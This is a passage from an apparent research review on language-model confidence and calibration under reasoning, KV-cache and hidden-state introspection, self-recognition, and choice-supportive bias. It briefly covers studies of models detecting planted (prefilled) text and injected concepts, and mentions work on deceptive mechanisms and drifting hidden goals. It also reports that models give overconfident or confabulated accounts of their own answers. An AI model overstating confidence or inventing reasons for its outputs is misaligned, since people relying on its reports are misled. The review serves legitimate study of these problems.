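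*Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) points out that this total isn't the same as the probability the model gives when it answers without reasoning. A real model also has far too many possible paths to add up, as *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (2023) notes. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) describes sampling many runs and comparing their answers to estimate which answers many paths support. In ten runs, about six would end with Turku. Averaging the final answer's probability over the same ten runs would give about 0.98, because the model assigns a high probability to whichever answer each run reaches.

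*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports this problem from a preregistered attempt to test token probabilities against correctness. If the reasoning had already named option C as the answer, the probability of C at the end was heavily biased. One measure in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* is meant to correct for this by combining confidence in the current step with confidence in earlier steps.

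### Confidence in answers about images

Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, compared three confidence measures on questions about images, using open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Token-level confidence was the probability of the final answer. For self-reported confidence, they asked the model whether its answer was right and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no". For consistency, they sampled ten answers.

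The table shows how well each measure ranked Qwen3-VL 8B's right answers above its wrong ones, first without reasoning and then with it. A score of 1 is a perfect ranking, and 0 is no better than random.

| Questions | Answer probability | Self-reported confidence | Agreement among samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pet breeds | 0.71 → 0.23 | 0.71 → 0.31 | 0.53 → 0.26 |
| General knowledge (OK-VQA) | 0.53 → 0.24 | 0.47 → 0.44 | 0.44 → 0.48 |
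| University subjects (MMMU-Pro) | 0.45 → 0.12 | 0.38 → 0.41 | 0.11 → 0.43 |
| Mathematics (MathVista) | 0.43 → 0.22 | 0.47 → 0.56 | 0.35 → 0.68 |

Answer probability got worse on all four sets, even though reasoning made the model more accurate on the last two. Agreement worked about as well or better on every set except pet breeds, where reasoning slightly lowered accuracy. Reasoning reduced the calibration error of agreement in all 16 combinations of model and question set that Welch and colleagues could compare. The error was often still large, for example 0.34 for Qwen3-VL 8B on the university questions, because a model can reach the same wrong answer through many different chains of reasoning.

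Welch and colleagues tracked the model's confidence by cutting its reasoning off at successive points and measuring the probability of the answer it would eventually give. On the mathematics questions, this probability rose at almost the same rate whether the answer was right or wrong. An equal rise wouldn't change the ranking by itself, but probabilities can't go above 1. If reasoning pushes nearly all of them close to 1, as in the Halme example, they barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

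Answers also tended to have a higher probability the more often the reasoning mentioned them, even when they were wrong. To test whether the mentions caused this, Welch and colleagues masked them and recalculated the probability of the same answer. On the general-knowledge questions where the reasoning named the answer, masking the mentions raised the ranking score from 0.14 to 0.48, close to the 0.50 without reasoning. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21.

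Masking the answer helped much less on the mathematics questions, raising the score from 0.12 to only 0.20, compared with 0.52 without reasoning. This is weaker support for the paper's explanation but doesn't rule it out, because reasoning can determine an answer without naming it, for example by ending with a sum that has only one result.

### A proof that assumes the model never changes its mind

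Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, argue that beyond some point, more reasoning makes a model overconfident. They gave Llama 3.1 8B 47 trick questions with four instructions about how much to reason, then asked for its confidence as a number from 0 to 1. Average confidence in the table is their reported accuracy plus their reported gap.

| Instruction | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | Gap |
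|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 46.1% | 95.4% | 49.3 points |
| Write two or three sentences first | 73.2% | 98.1% | 24.9 points |
| Work step by step | 65.3% | 98.9% | 33.6 points |
| Try several approaches and check them | 73.9% | 98.4% | 24.5 points |

Confidence rose, but it had little room to rise. The most thorough reasoning halved the gap between confidence and accuracy. The gap grew only between the brief and the step-by-step instructions, mostly because accuracy fell. The paper also reports calibration errors of 0.015 to 0.104, but these and the gaps can't both be right, because under the paper's formula the error must be at least as large as the gap.

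The whole experiment also included a larger model tested without reasoning, and only 42% of all responses were usable. Hiremath and Hiremath acknowledge that a model may be less likely to give a usable response when it is unsure, which would make it look more confident than it is.

Their proposition is that longer reasoning raises stated confidence even when it makes the answer no more accurate. In the proof, the model draws a first hypothesis, h₀, and then writes its reasoning one token at a time. Tokens that support h₀ make further support more likely, so the expected share of supporting tokens never falls. The proof assumes that stated confidence rises with this share. Whether the answer is right depends only on h₀, which stays fixed.

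The conclusion therefore holds only for a model that keeps its first hypothesis. Such a model could never switch from Helsinki to Turku, and its accuracy would not change however long it reasoned, but in the experiment accuracy rose from 46% to 74%. Hiremath and Hiremath accept that real models can revise their hypotheses and present the proposition as a simplified account.

A model that can change its answer may have good reason to become more confident. Suppose it starts out 60% sure of Turku and then looks for facts that conflict with it. If such a check would expose a wrong city half the time and cast doubt on the right one 5% of the time, finding no conflict should raise the model's confidence to

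(0.6 × 0.95) / (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.74

Finding a conflict should lower the probability of Turku to 0.13. The rise to 0.74 is justified because the check could have found a conflict. Text that only elaborates on Turku doesn't test the answer in this way.

### When reasoning improves stated confidence

Backtracking seems to help models state their confidence more accurately. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models, all with about 32 billion parameters, with counterparts that don't reason at length. The models chose one of ten confidence levels, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". The reasoning models were better calibrated on every measure in 33 of 36 comparisons.

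Higher accuracy can't explain all of this. On trivia questions, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and its counterpart had similar accuracy (72.7% and 71.8%), but their calibration errors were 0.042 and 0.129. When the researchers stopped the reasoning at different points and asked for an answer and a confidence level, the reasoning models were generally better calibrated at later points.

Yoon and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 edit R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's reasoning and asked the model for its confidence again. Removing the alternatives and backtracking raised the calibration error on trivia from 0.042 to 0.161, about the same as the 0.150 measured with no reasoning. This edit kept only the text that supported the final answer, so it also deleted evidence against that answer.

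Removing only hedges such as "I think" and "maybe" raised the error to 0.109. The model then gave almost every answer a confidence of either 95% or 65%. The hedges had therefore been affecting the model's stated confidence, which is direct evidence that doubt in the reasoning can carry forward through the text. Without them, the model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than before, with AUROC rising from 0.782 to 0.837.

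More reasoning doesn't always make stated confidence better calibrated. Adding "Wait," to make the models continue brought no reliable improvement, and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B rarely stated a confidence below 55%. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found that deeper reasoning improved calibration when it improved accuracy. On the difficult factual questions of SimpleQA, where accuracy had stopped rising, it made calibration worse, and models became more confident in answers that remained wrong.

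Yoon and colleagues disagree with Welch and colleagues partly because the two groups measured different things. The probability of "Turku" at the end of a chain of thought shows whether that word fits the text, while a stated confidence level is a separate judgement that can reflect the hedges and rejected alternatives along the way. This doesn't explain the whole disagreement, because Welch and colleagues also tested self-reported confidence in a version of Qwen3-VL 8B trained to reason, and it ranked answers less well on all four question sets than the self-reported confidence of the ordinary version without reasoning.

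Training can teach a model to revise its stated confidence in the right direction. *CALIBER* had models state their confidence before reasoning and again after answering. It trained the first estimate to match the share of the model's attempts at that question that succeeded, and the second to match whether this particular answer was right. On types of question absent from its training, the 7-billion-parameter model raised its confidence by an average of 5.0 percentage points when its answer was right and lowered it by 3.6 when it was wrong. These corrections are small, and on SimpleQA, where the model was right only 5% of the time, its calibration error was still 0.296.

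### Falling entropy

*Think or Not?* (2025) also used token probabilities, as Welch and colleagues did, but reached a more favourable view of reasoning. After each step of QwQ-32B's reasoning, the researchers prompted it for an answer and calculated the entropy over the possible answers. On questions the model eventually answered correctly, entropy fell and the probability of the correct option rose. On a set of true-or-false logic puzzles, entropy rose at first before falling, perhaps because the early steps raised reasons to doubt the model's first answer.

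Looking only at reasoning that ends correctly can't show that falling entropy is a sign of correctness, because entropy can also fall as a wrong answer becomes more probable. Entropy before any reasoning was a more useful sign, because it was lower for questions the model later got right.

The researchers also tried ending the reasoning once entropy was low enough, which cut the number of tokens by 51% and raised average accuracy by 1.1% over six sets of questions. Low entropy is a useful signal to stop even when the answer is wrong, because more reasoning is unlikely to change it.

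### Is "wait" a sign of doubt?

Reasoning models often write "Wait" or "Alternatively" when they go back over their work. Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Oops, Wait*, measured the probability of such words at the start of each paragraph of reasoning. In R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, "Wait" averaged 15.4% when the final answer was right and 25.8% when it was wrong. "Therefore" averaged 4.1% when the answer was right and 1.6% when it was wrong. Stated confidence tended to be higher when words associated with right answers outweighed those associated with wrong ones.

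Hwang and colleagues found that the probability of the correct answer often jumped suddenly during reasoning. Before the jump, "Wait" tended to introduce a new idea or a correction, while after it the model was usually rechecking an answer it had already reached. Counting every "Wait" as doubt would therefore mix real uncertainty with routine checks.

How often these words appear also depends on what else is in the transcript. *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) found that recent models, including Qwen3.5-27B and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, wrote up to 74% less reasoning when the problem came with other material, such as Shakespeare's plays or an unrelated earlier question. To rule out differences in the earlier reasoning, Rodionov and colleagues deleted the last 64 tokens of existing reasoning by Qwen3-32B and had the model write that ending again. With about 16,000 tokens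 of irrelevant text in the prompt, the share of endings containing "Wait" fell from 11% to 5%, and the share containing "Maybe" fell from 23% to 9%. The problem and the earlier reasoning were the same, so a lack of hedges may be due only to a long prompt.

### Token confidence and the length of the reasoning

Another method, DeepConf, measures confidence throughout the reasoning, not just at the answer. It gives each position a score based on the 20 most likely tokens, and the score is high when one of them has nearly all the probability. It then averages the scores over every stretch of 2,048 tokens and judges the whole chain of thought by the lowest average.

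*Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (Mallappa, 2026) tested DeepConf on 8,000 chains from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, with 16 attempts at each of 500 mathematics problems. Among attempts at the same problem, DeepConf's score separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.585 on competition problems and 0.625 on school problems. Preferring the shorter chain gave 0.715 and 0.636. After Mallappa removed the part of the score that length could explain, its AUROC was 0.486 and 0.520, which is no better than chance.

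Part of the explanation is statistical. Token confidence drifts slowly, so a longer chain has more chances to include a long stretch of low confidence. Similarly, the coldest week in ten years is usually colder than the coldest week in one year, even if the climate hasn't changed. Mallappa confirmed this effect within single chains. On the competition problems, the lowest average fell by 0.74 as a chain grew from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens. Shuffling the tokens, which removes the slow drift, reduced that drop to 0.15.

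Confidence also dropped sharply at words such as "Wait" and recovered over about 50 tokens. The drop looked the same in right and wrong chains, but wrong chains had slightly more of these words (on the competition problems, 6.7 per thousand tokens compared with 5.8 in right chains).

Mallappa tested one very small model on two sets of problems, while DeepConf's developers reported gains with much larger models on harder problems. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) uses the whole sequence of token confidences to predict whether an answer is right, which could pick up patterns that the lowest average misses. The sequence also reveals the chain's length, so a fair test would compare this predictor with one that uses length alone.

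## Can a model still tell that it was guessing?

The transcript doesn't record that 1961 had a probability of only 0.40, but the model also carries forward part of the computation that produced that probability, so it might still be able to tell that the year was a guess.

### Hidden states and the KV cache

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a hidden state for that token, a long list of numbers. The open model OLMo 3 32B, for example, has 64 layers and 5,120 numbers in each hidden state. The last layer's state at the newest token determines the scores for each possible next token. In "Halme was born in", the states at "in" produce the probabilities 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25.

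The model uses attention to pass information from earlier tokens to later ones. At every layer, it computes two lists of numbers from each token's hidden state, a key and a value. It then compares a later token's query, another list of numbers, with the earlier tokens' keys to decide how much weight each earlier token gets, and adds the weighted values to the later token's state. The software stores the keys and values in the KV cache to avoid computing them again.

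After 1961 is picked, the cache still holds the keys and values at "in", and every later token can attend to them. Even if the cache is cleared, the same model will recompute them when it reads the same transcript, apart from small rounding differences. This is because the states at each position depend only on the tokens up to that point. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues rely on this in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026). To study a model's confidence, they paste its answer back into a prompt, which puts the model in the same internal state as if it had just generated the answer.

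### What the cache leaves out

Later tokens can't attend to the final distribution. Each layer computes its keys and values from the hidden states that enter it, and the next-token probabilities come from the state that leaves the last layer. The cache therefore contains most of the information used to compute the 0.40 probability, but not the probability itself.

The cache also contains no record of the draw. Software outside the model picks the token, and the cache would be identical if a person had typed "1961" at the same point. The model can work out that 1961 was one of several likely years, but it has to infer whether it chose the year at random. It also has to infer its decoding settings. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), a Gemini model asked to report its sampling temperature replied that it had no direct access to the setting but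 could estimate it from its responses. A human reader could also estimate the temperature from those responses.

A different model reading the transcript computes its own states, which reflect its own uncertainty. It might give 1961 a probability of 0.80, or 0.05. Summarising or shortening the transcript also changes the states, because they depend on all the earlier text. The original model might still be uncertain about the year when it reads a summary, because it has little information about Halme. But if its uncertainty came from two conflicting web pages that the summary leaves out, the new computation wouldn't reproduce that uncertainty.

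### A signal for surprise

In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) found that hidden states in Llama 3.1 70B track how surprising the latest token was. Surprise is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave the token beforehand. They grouped hidden states by surprise and averaged each group to get a series of points from low to high surprise. Pushing the model's states towards a high-surprise point, without changing the text, raised the entropy of the next-token distribution, and pushing them towards a low-surprise point reduced it.

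The hidden states also contain a readable estimate of the model's entropy, but pushing the states across the estimate's full range of 0.93 nats (units of entropy based on natural logarithms) changed the actual entropy by only 0.04 nats in chat conversations. The two tests used different layers and strengths, so their results aren't exactly comparable. Still, they show that researchers can find information about uncertainty in a model's states even where the model makes little use of it.

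To measure the effect of surprise in normal operation, Asvin G. and Lindsey added a single token to a fixed text and compared the entropy before it, H, with the entropy after it, H′. They repeated this with likely and unlikely tokens and found a roughly linear relation:

(H′ − H) / H ≈ a × (S − H) / H + β

Here S is the added token's surprise. Entropy is the average surprise of a token sampled at T = 1, so S − H is the excess surprise, meaning how much more surprising the token was than expected. The number a measures how strongly entropy responds to it, and β is the relative change after a token that was exactly as surprising as expected. For Halme's birth year, H is 1.08:

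| Year | Probability | Surprise, S | Relative excess, (S − H) / H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 0.40 | 0.92 | −0.15 |
| 1962 | 0.35 | 1.05 | −0.03 |
| 1963 | 0.25 | 1.39 | +0.28 |

The value of a was similar for the base model and for the post-trained model, with or without chat formatting. β was near zero when either model read web text, but strongly negative when the post-trained model was replying in a chat. If β were −0.5, a token exactly as surprising as expected would halve the entropy. But the chat measurements all came from the first token of a reply, so some of the difference may come from the position rather than the format.

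This signal could help a model spot a guess. The surprise of 1961 is 0.92, compared with 0.01 for the famous musician's birth year, which has a probability of 0.99. Excess surprise is less helpful because it averages zero over many sampled tokens, however unsure the model is. Like entropy, neither measure can distinguish doubt about a fact from having several ways to word it.

### Lower entropy on its own text

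Asvin G. and Lindsey also report that post-trained models' entropy is three to four times lower on their own output than on other text. Some of this difference comes from formatting. Llama 3.1 70B had a median entropy of 0.02 nats on its own chat replies and 1.74 nats on web pages without chat formatting.

In a fairer comparison, five models answered the same 20 open-ended questions, and each model then read all five sets of answers in the same format. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. The gap between a model's own answers and the others' was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and between 0.1 and 0.4 nats in models with about 70 billion. The base version of Llama showed no such gap when it read the same answers. In OLMo 3 32B, the gap appeared after training on example replies, but only in the assistant's turn. Training on preferences then extended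 it to other formats.

Asvin G. and Lindsey call this implicit self-recognition. It may require little more than the surprise signal. A model's own text consists mostly of tokens to which it assigned high probability, and a run of unsurprising tokens lowers entropy. Even the base model's entropy fell steadily when it generated text at a low temperature.

Ortega and colleagues argued that a model should recognise its own words so that it can avoid treating them as evidence. Self-recognition of this kind doesn't show that a model avoids doing that. A model that discounted its guess would still be 40% sure of 1961 after writing it. These experiments instead measured entropy over the next word in answers to questions such as how vaccines work, where lower entropy could mean greater certainty about facts or just a more predictable style.

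### Does a model settle on an answer before writing it?

Murray Shanahan and colleagues use the game of twenty questions to argue that a model doesn't fix its answer in advance. The model says it has thought of an object and answers questions about it. If the user regenerates the reply that reveals the object several times, the model may name a different object each time, all consistent with its earlier answers.

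Shkolnikov's *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) gives a simple argument for the same conclusion. Suppose a user tells a model to choose a secret number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE". Many copies of the game run with greedy decoding until the user asks for the number, so they all have the same text and internal state. If the model then samples its reply and says 7 in one copy and 3 in another, neither number can have been a secret choice stored in that copy.

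In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran a version of this game with ten numbers or ten named things to choose from. After each question and answer, they copied the conversation and, in the copy, asked the model which item it had picked. GPT-4o changed its reply on 43% of turns with numbers and 23% of turns with named things, even at temperature zero. Across all the models they tested, nearly every game contained at least one change. Luo and colleagues interpret this as a hidden goal that drifts. Shkolnikov objects that asking the question changes the model's state, so the reply shows which item the model favours at that moment, not that it had ever picked one.

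Results from Asvin G. and Lindsey seem to support the opposite view. They gave Llama 3.1 70B open requests such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting" and sampled 50 replies to each. In all eight subject areas, the post-trained model's replies concentrated on fewer topics than the base model's. The researchers then forced some replies to begin with another topic, for example "Haggis is", and compared them with replies that had the same opening but followed a request to describe haggis. Entropy over the rest of the reply was higher in the forced replies for the post-trained model and lower for the base model. They conclude that the post-trained model commits to a topic before its first token.

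The two accounts fit together if "commits" means that one option already has most of the probability. If a model would name the same food in 48 runs out of 50, its state before the reply largely determines the topic. With Halme's birth year, the same state can lead to 1961, 1962 or 1963, and nothing in it indicates that the model will write 1961. A model that attends to its states from before the year could therefore find evidence of uncertainty, but not of an earlier decision to write 1961.

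Models can also prepare for a word that comes slightly later. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) found internal features in Qwen3 models that represent a coming word such as "accountant" and cause the model to write "an" instead of "a". This ability grew with size in models of up to 14 billion parameters, but even the larger ones seldom planned far ahead when they wrote rhyming couplets. So a model probably hasn't settled most of the details in a long answer before it reaches them.

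### Disowning a word

A model can sometimes use its earlier states to judge whether it meant to say a word. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) showed Anthropic's Claude models a sentence and asked what word came to mind, but forced the reply to be a random word such as "bread". When Lindsey asked in the next turn whether they had meant to say that word, the models usually called it an accident.

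Lindsey then repeated the test, but added the pattern of internal activity associated with "bread" to the model's hidden states while it read the sentence, before the forced reply. The model now more often said that it had meant the word, and sometimes made up a reason for it. Adding the same pattern after the forced reply had no similar effect. To check that adding just any pattern wouldn't do the same, Lindsey also added patterns for unrelated words, and counted only the additional effect of the matching pattern. Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, the effect was largest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, though many of the other models showed it to some degree.

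The result suggests that the model compares the word with something it computed earlier. In principle it could instead recompute what it would have said, and Lindsey notes that it might do both. Introspection was also generally unreliable. In a separate test, he injected a concept and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time, at the layer and strength that worked best.

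Asvin G. and Lindsey looked for the stored information by editing the KV cache. They told Llama 3.1 70B that researchers might have written the start of its reply, and asked it afterwards whether they had. In five subject areas where the model reliably noticed a planted opening, it gave the verdict "prefilled" a probability of 0.56 to 0.99. They then replaced the cached keys and values for the user's request (for example, "Think of a food") with those for a different one ("Describe haggis"). The probability fell below 0.01 in four areas and to 0.16 in the fifth. The edit still worked when they made it after the reply was complete, so the model must read the cache when it gives its verdict.

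They interpret the cached information as the model's intention. A simpler possible explanation is that the model only checks whether the reply matches the request. Because the replacement contains the request for haggis, that check would change the model's verdict in the same way.

The experiment also shows that a model may not use the surprise signal for this judgement. Applying only the part of the edit along the surprise and entropy directions didn't change the verdict, while the rest of the edit reproduced the full effect. When asked whether a text is its own, Llama therefore uses information separate from the signal that affects how confidently it continues that text.

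Newer models can also disown planted text. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.5 disowned planted text in 9% to 35% of cases where the text went against its preferences, and never disowned unaltered text.

All of these tests depend on text that the model was unlikely to write. Halme's "1961" was the model's most likely year, so a check of whether the model might have written it will correctly classify it as intended output. That result doesn't show whether the model knew the year or guessed it.

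### From a hidden signal to a report

*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) tested whether information can reach a later turn through the cache alone. The researchers injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder 32B while it processed the first turn of a conversation whose text was fixed. They then removed the injection and asked the model whether a concept had been injected. The probability of "yes" was 0.3% with an injection and 0.2% without. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model could access its earlier states, these probabilities were 39.9% and 0.8%.

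The information was present even though the model responded weakly to the plain question. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues converted the hidden states at each layer into word probabilities and found a strong "yes" signal around layers 58 to 62 of 64, which the last few layers then suppressed. The document doesn't help every model, since it made Llama 3.3 70B less accurate.

Other researchers have looked for the parts of a model that turn such a signal into an answer. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes two stages: "evidence carrier" features respond to the injection, then switch off "gate" features that otherwise produce a "no". In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (2026), Zou, Sun and colleagues found a similar division among attention heads, the units within a layer that each compute attention separately. They altered the hidden state at one of ten positions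 and asked three open models which position it was, with "none" as another option. The models named the right position in 44% to 66% of trials on average, where chance is about 10%. One group of heads influenced whether a model reported any change, and one or two later heads helped select the position. When the researchers reset the first group, the models mostly stopped reporting changes, even though the later heads still received information about the position.

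Models also detect that something happened more easily than they identify what it was. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated Lindsey's injected-thought test on two large open models with 821 concepts. At the best layers, Qwen3 235B reported an injection in 54% of usable replies and Llama 3.1 405B in 32%, and there were no false alarms in 80 trials without an injection. Neither model named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer, and 75% of the wrong concepts Qwen named were "apple". Some of the "yes" answers were also unreliable. In 29% of trials under one injection setting, Qwen reported feeling as if it had hands.

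*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) shows most clearly that a model's states can contain information the model can't report. The researchers altered OLMo 3 32B's hidden states for one of nine sentences and asked the model which sentence it was. They also trained a simple classifier to find the altered sentence from the model's hidden state just before it answered. Early in the model's training, the classifier was right 98.3% of the time and the model 11.1%, which is chance. By the end of base training, the classifier reached 99.1% and the model 89.6%. The model's score depended heavily on which layer the researchers altered, and fell to 37.7% when they made the change six layers later.

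The classifier scored 37.2% even on an untrained network. An alteration leaves traces simply because attention passes information forward, so finding a trace doesn't show that the model can examine itself.

### Does a model use the signal to judge its guesses?

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that a model can report an injection without representing its own thinking. They added trials in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept without any change to its hidden states. Four open models often reported an injection in these trials too, even when told to distinguish the two cases. The models may only have been reacting to something unusual. Singh and colleagues want evidence that a model represents facts about its own processing, such as "my answer was produced by guessing".

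The closest evidence on guessing comes from studies of stated confidence. Kumaran and colleagues asked the open model Gemma 3 27B for short factual answers and a confidence level, then altered its hidden states at different positions. Changes at the position that produced the first word of the answer (the equivalent of "in" in the Halme example) had no effect on its stated confidence, but changes at the line break just after the answer had a large effect. The hidden state at the line break explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence, while six measures based on the answer's token probabilities together explained only 10%.

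Gemma therefore seems to evaluate its answer after writing it, with little direct use of the state that produced it. Some of the earlier uncertainty could still contribute indirectly, because the line break attends to the answer's tokens, whose states can contain traces of how likely those tokens were.

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, showed Gemma its own answers and asked whether each was correct. It accepted 98% of the right answers but also 68% of the wrong ones. Among the wrong answers, the original token probabilities predicted which ones it would reject no better than chance (AUROC 0.48). If Gemma had relied on its original doubt, it should have rejected more of the low-probability errors. Its stated confidence predicted the rejections better (AUROC 0.74). All the answers came from greedy decoding, so the test didn't include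 unlikely words that sampling had picked. Gemma also had to judge whether an answer was correct, not whether it had been a guess, so it could rightly accept a lucky guess.

If somebody asks a model whether "1961" was a guess, it can give a sensible answer by evaluating the question afresh. It may say yes because it has little information about Halme, without using anything it computed before picking the year. To test whether the answer instead depends on the original uncertainty, a researcher could keep the text fixed and replace only the cached keys and values at "in" with those from a case where the model gave 1961 a 99% probability. If the model then stopped calling the year a guess, its original answer must have depended on the stored uncertainty.

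## Does a model overtrust its own earlier answer?

When a model reconsiders whether Halme was born in 1961, its earlier answer, "1961", is usually still in the transcript. The new judgement is less useful if that earlier answer raises the model's confidence in the year. Psychologists have found that people tend to favour an option once they have chosen it, which they call choice-supportive bias. In a language model, the term means higher confidence in an answer merely because the transcript shows it as the model's own.

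### Hiding the first answer

This bias is hard to isolate in people because they remember what they chose, but a researcher can delete a model's answer from the transcript and ask again. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) did this with Google's Gemma 3 12B, using 2,000 two-option questions about the latitudes of cities.

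The researchers first recorded Gemma's answer to a question and the probability it gave each option. A second prompt then repeated the question and either showed the first answer or replaced it with "xx". This prompt also included advice from a fictional language model with a stated accuracy of 50% to 100%. The advice agreed with the first answer, opposed it, or was neutral, with "xx" in place of an answer. Gemma then gave a final answer.

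Averaged over all the advice, Gemma switched answers in 13.1% of cases when its first answer was visible and in 32.5% when it was hidden. Some of the switches with the answer hidden were probably just new random draws, because the researchers sampled at temperature 1.

Confidence is a cleaner measure because it doesn't depend on the draw. Kumaran and colleagues calculated it from the probabilities of the two options, after adjusting them to match the model's accuracy more closely. Seeing the first answer raised the model's confidence in it by 0.21.

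The comparison with neutral advice best isolates the effect of the model's own words. The second prompt contains nothing new about the city, so confidence should not change. On average, it ended up 0.001 too high when the first answer was hidden and 0.210 too high when it was visible. Gemma never switched its answer when the first one was visible. A rise of 0.210 would take a model from 60% sure that Halme was born in Turku to 81% sure.

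The other models that could follow the advice showed the same bias. Seeing the first answer raised GPT-4o's confidence by 0.14. OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview changed its answer in 18.1% of cases when the answer was visible and 42.6% when it was hidden. *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* adapted tests from human psychology for 19 models and found that the models may also describe or rate options in ways that favour their initial choices.

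### Does it matter whose answer it is?

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether a model simply copies the answer it sees. They asked Gemma which of two numbers was even and sometimes replaced its first answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed 74.5% of these planted wrong answers but only 8.8% of its own correct ones, so it wasn't simply copying. But this task is so easy that the model can answer correctly whatever the transcript contains. Copying could play a larger role when the model is uncertain, as it is about Halme.

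Another possibility is that models give text in the prompt more weight than knowledge from training. To test this, the researchers invented 400 cities and put all their latitudes in the prompt, so that the first answer and the facts needed to check it were both there. Gemma still switched less often when it could see its answer (17.2% compared with 33.2%).

The bias disappeared when the prompt attributed the first answer to another model of similar size. Gemma then switched in 33.2% of cases with the answer visible and 31.3% with it hidden, which is not a significant difference. This complicates the argument from Ortega and colleagues that a model treats its own words like an expert's, because the attribution wouldn't matter if the model trusted all text equally. But the new prompt also described the other model's accuracy as unknown, and that warning alone could have reduced Gemma's trust.

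Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, put the same answer to a multiple-choice question in either the user's turn or the assistant's turn of a chat transcript, then asked the model how confident it was that the answer was right. They used three measures of confidence, including P(True), the probability a model gives to "true" when asked whether an answer is correct. The table shows how much higher confidence was when the answer was in the assistant's turn.

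| Measure of confidence | Average of six open models | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | +0.158 | +0.076 |
| Stated percentage | +0.181 | +0.112 |
| Choice of phrase, from "very low" to "very high" | +0.268 | +0.222 |

The researchers did this for all four options of each question, including ones the model would probably never have chosen. Placing an answer in the assistant's turn was therefore enough to raise the model's confidence in it, even if the model hadn't generated it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model treats an answer in its own turn as a sign that it was confident in that answer. This is unreliable when the model samples from a spread-out distribution, as it does for Halme's birth year.

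Their remedy is to paste the model's answer into the user's turn before asking for its confidence. In the open models, this reduced calibration error by an average of 0.10 to 0.26, depending on the measure. Some of the improvement probably comes from lowering confidence overall. Confidence in four competing options should total 100%, but it totaled between 198% and 315% with the answers in the assistant's turn, and still between 135% and 243% with them in the user's. The prompts also differed slightly, with "your answer" in one and "the answer" in the other.

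The effect may grow quickly when a model keeps answering. Welch and colleagues had Qwen3-VL 8B reason about and answer each of 200 mathematics questions several times, with its earlier reasoning and answers left in the transcript. After one round, the probability of its answer rose close to 1, but accuracy didn't improve. No user argued for or against the answer, so the rise came from the model's own text. The test had no version that hid the earlier answers, so it can't separate choice-supportive bias from copying or from the influence of the earlier reasoning.

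### Overreaction to objections

Gemma's trust in its first answer didn't make it stubborn. Suppose a model is 75% sure that Halme was born in Turku, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time names Helsinki. By Bayes' rule, the probability of Turku should fall to

(0.75 × 0.30) / (0.75 × 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.70) = 0.56

This is a drop of 0.19, and Turku remains the better answer. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma's confidence fell on average 2.58 times as much as Bayes' rule allows. A drop that large would lower the probability of Turku from 0.75 to about 0.27. Advice that agreed with the first answer had only 1.10 times the effect it should have had.

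With two options, a model that follows Bayes' rule should keep its answer whenever its confidence is higher than the adviser's accuracy. Kumaran and colleagues measured how confident Gemma had to be before it kept its hidden first answer more than half the time:

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Confidence needed under Bayes' rule | Confidence Gemma needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
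| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

An adviser with 50% accuracy is no better than a coin toss, so its advice should not change Gemma's answers. But Gemma usually changed answers in which its confidence was below 0.77.

Models also overreacted to opposing advice when they could see their first answer. After Kumaran and colleagues subtracted the boost from seeing it, opposing advice still had 2.0 times the proper effect. A model can therefore keep its answer after neutral advice but drop it when the advice disagrees. With the first answer visible, Gemma switched in none of the cases after neutral advice and in 39.2% after opposing advice. GPT-4o switched in 0.7% after neutral advice and in 83.8% after opposing advice.

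In Gemma, the two biases roughly cancelled out. When the advice opposed its answer, Gemma's final confidence was 0.086 too high if it could see that answer and 0.300 too low if the answer was hidden. In GPT-4o, the overreaction was stronger, and final confidence was 0.250 too low even with the answer visible. A reasonable final confidence can therefore result from two errors that offset each other.

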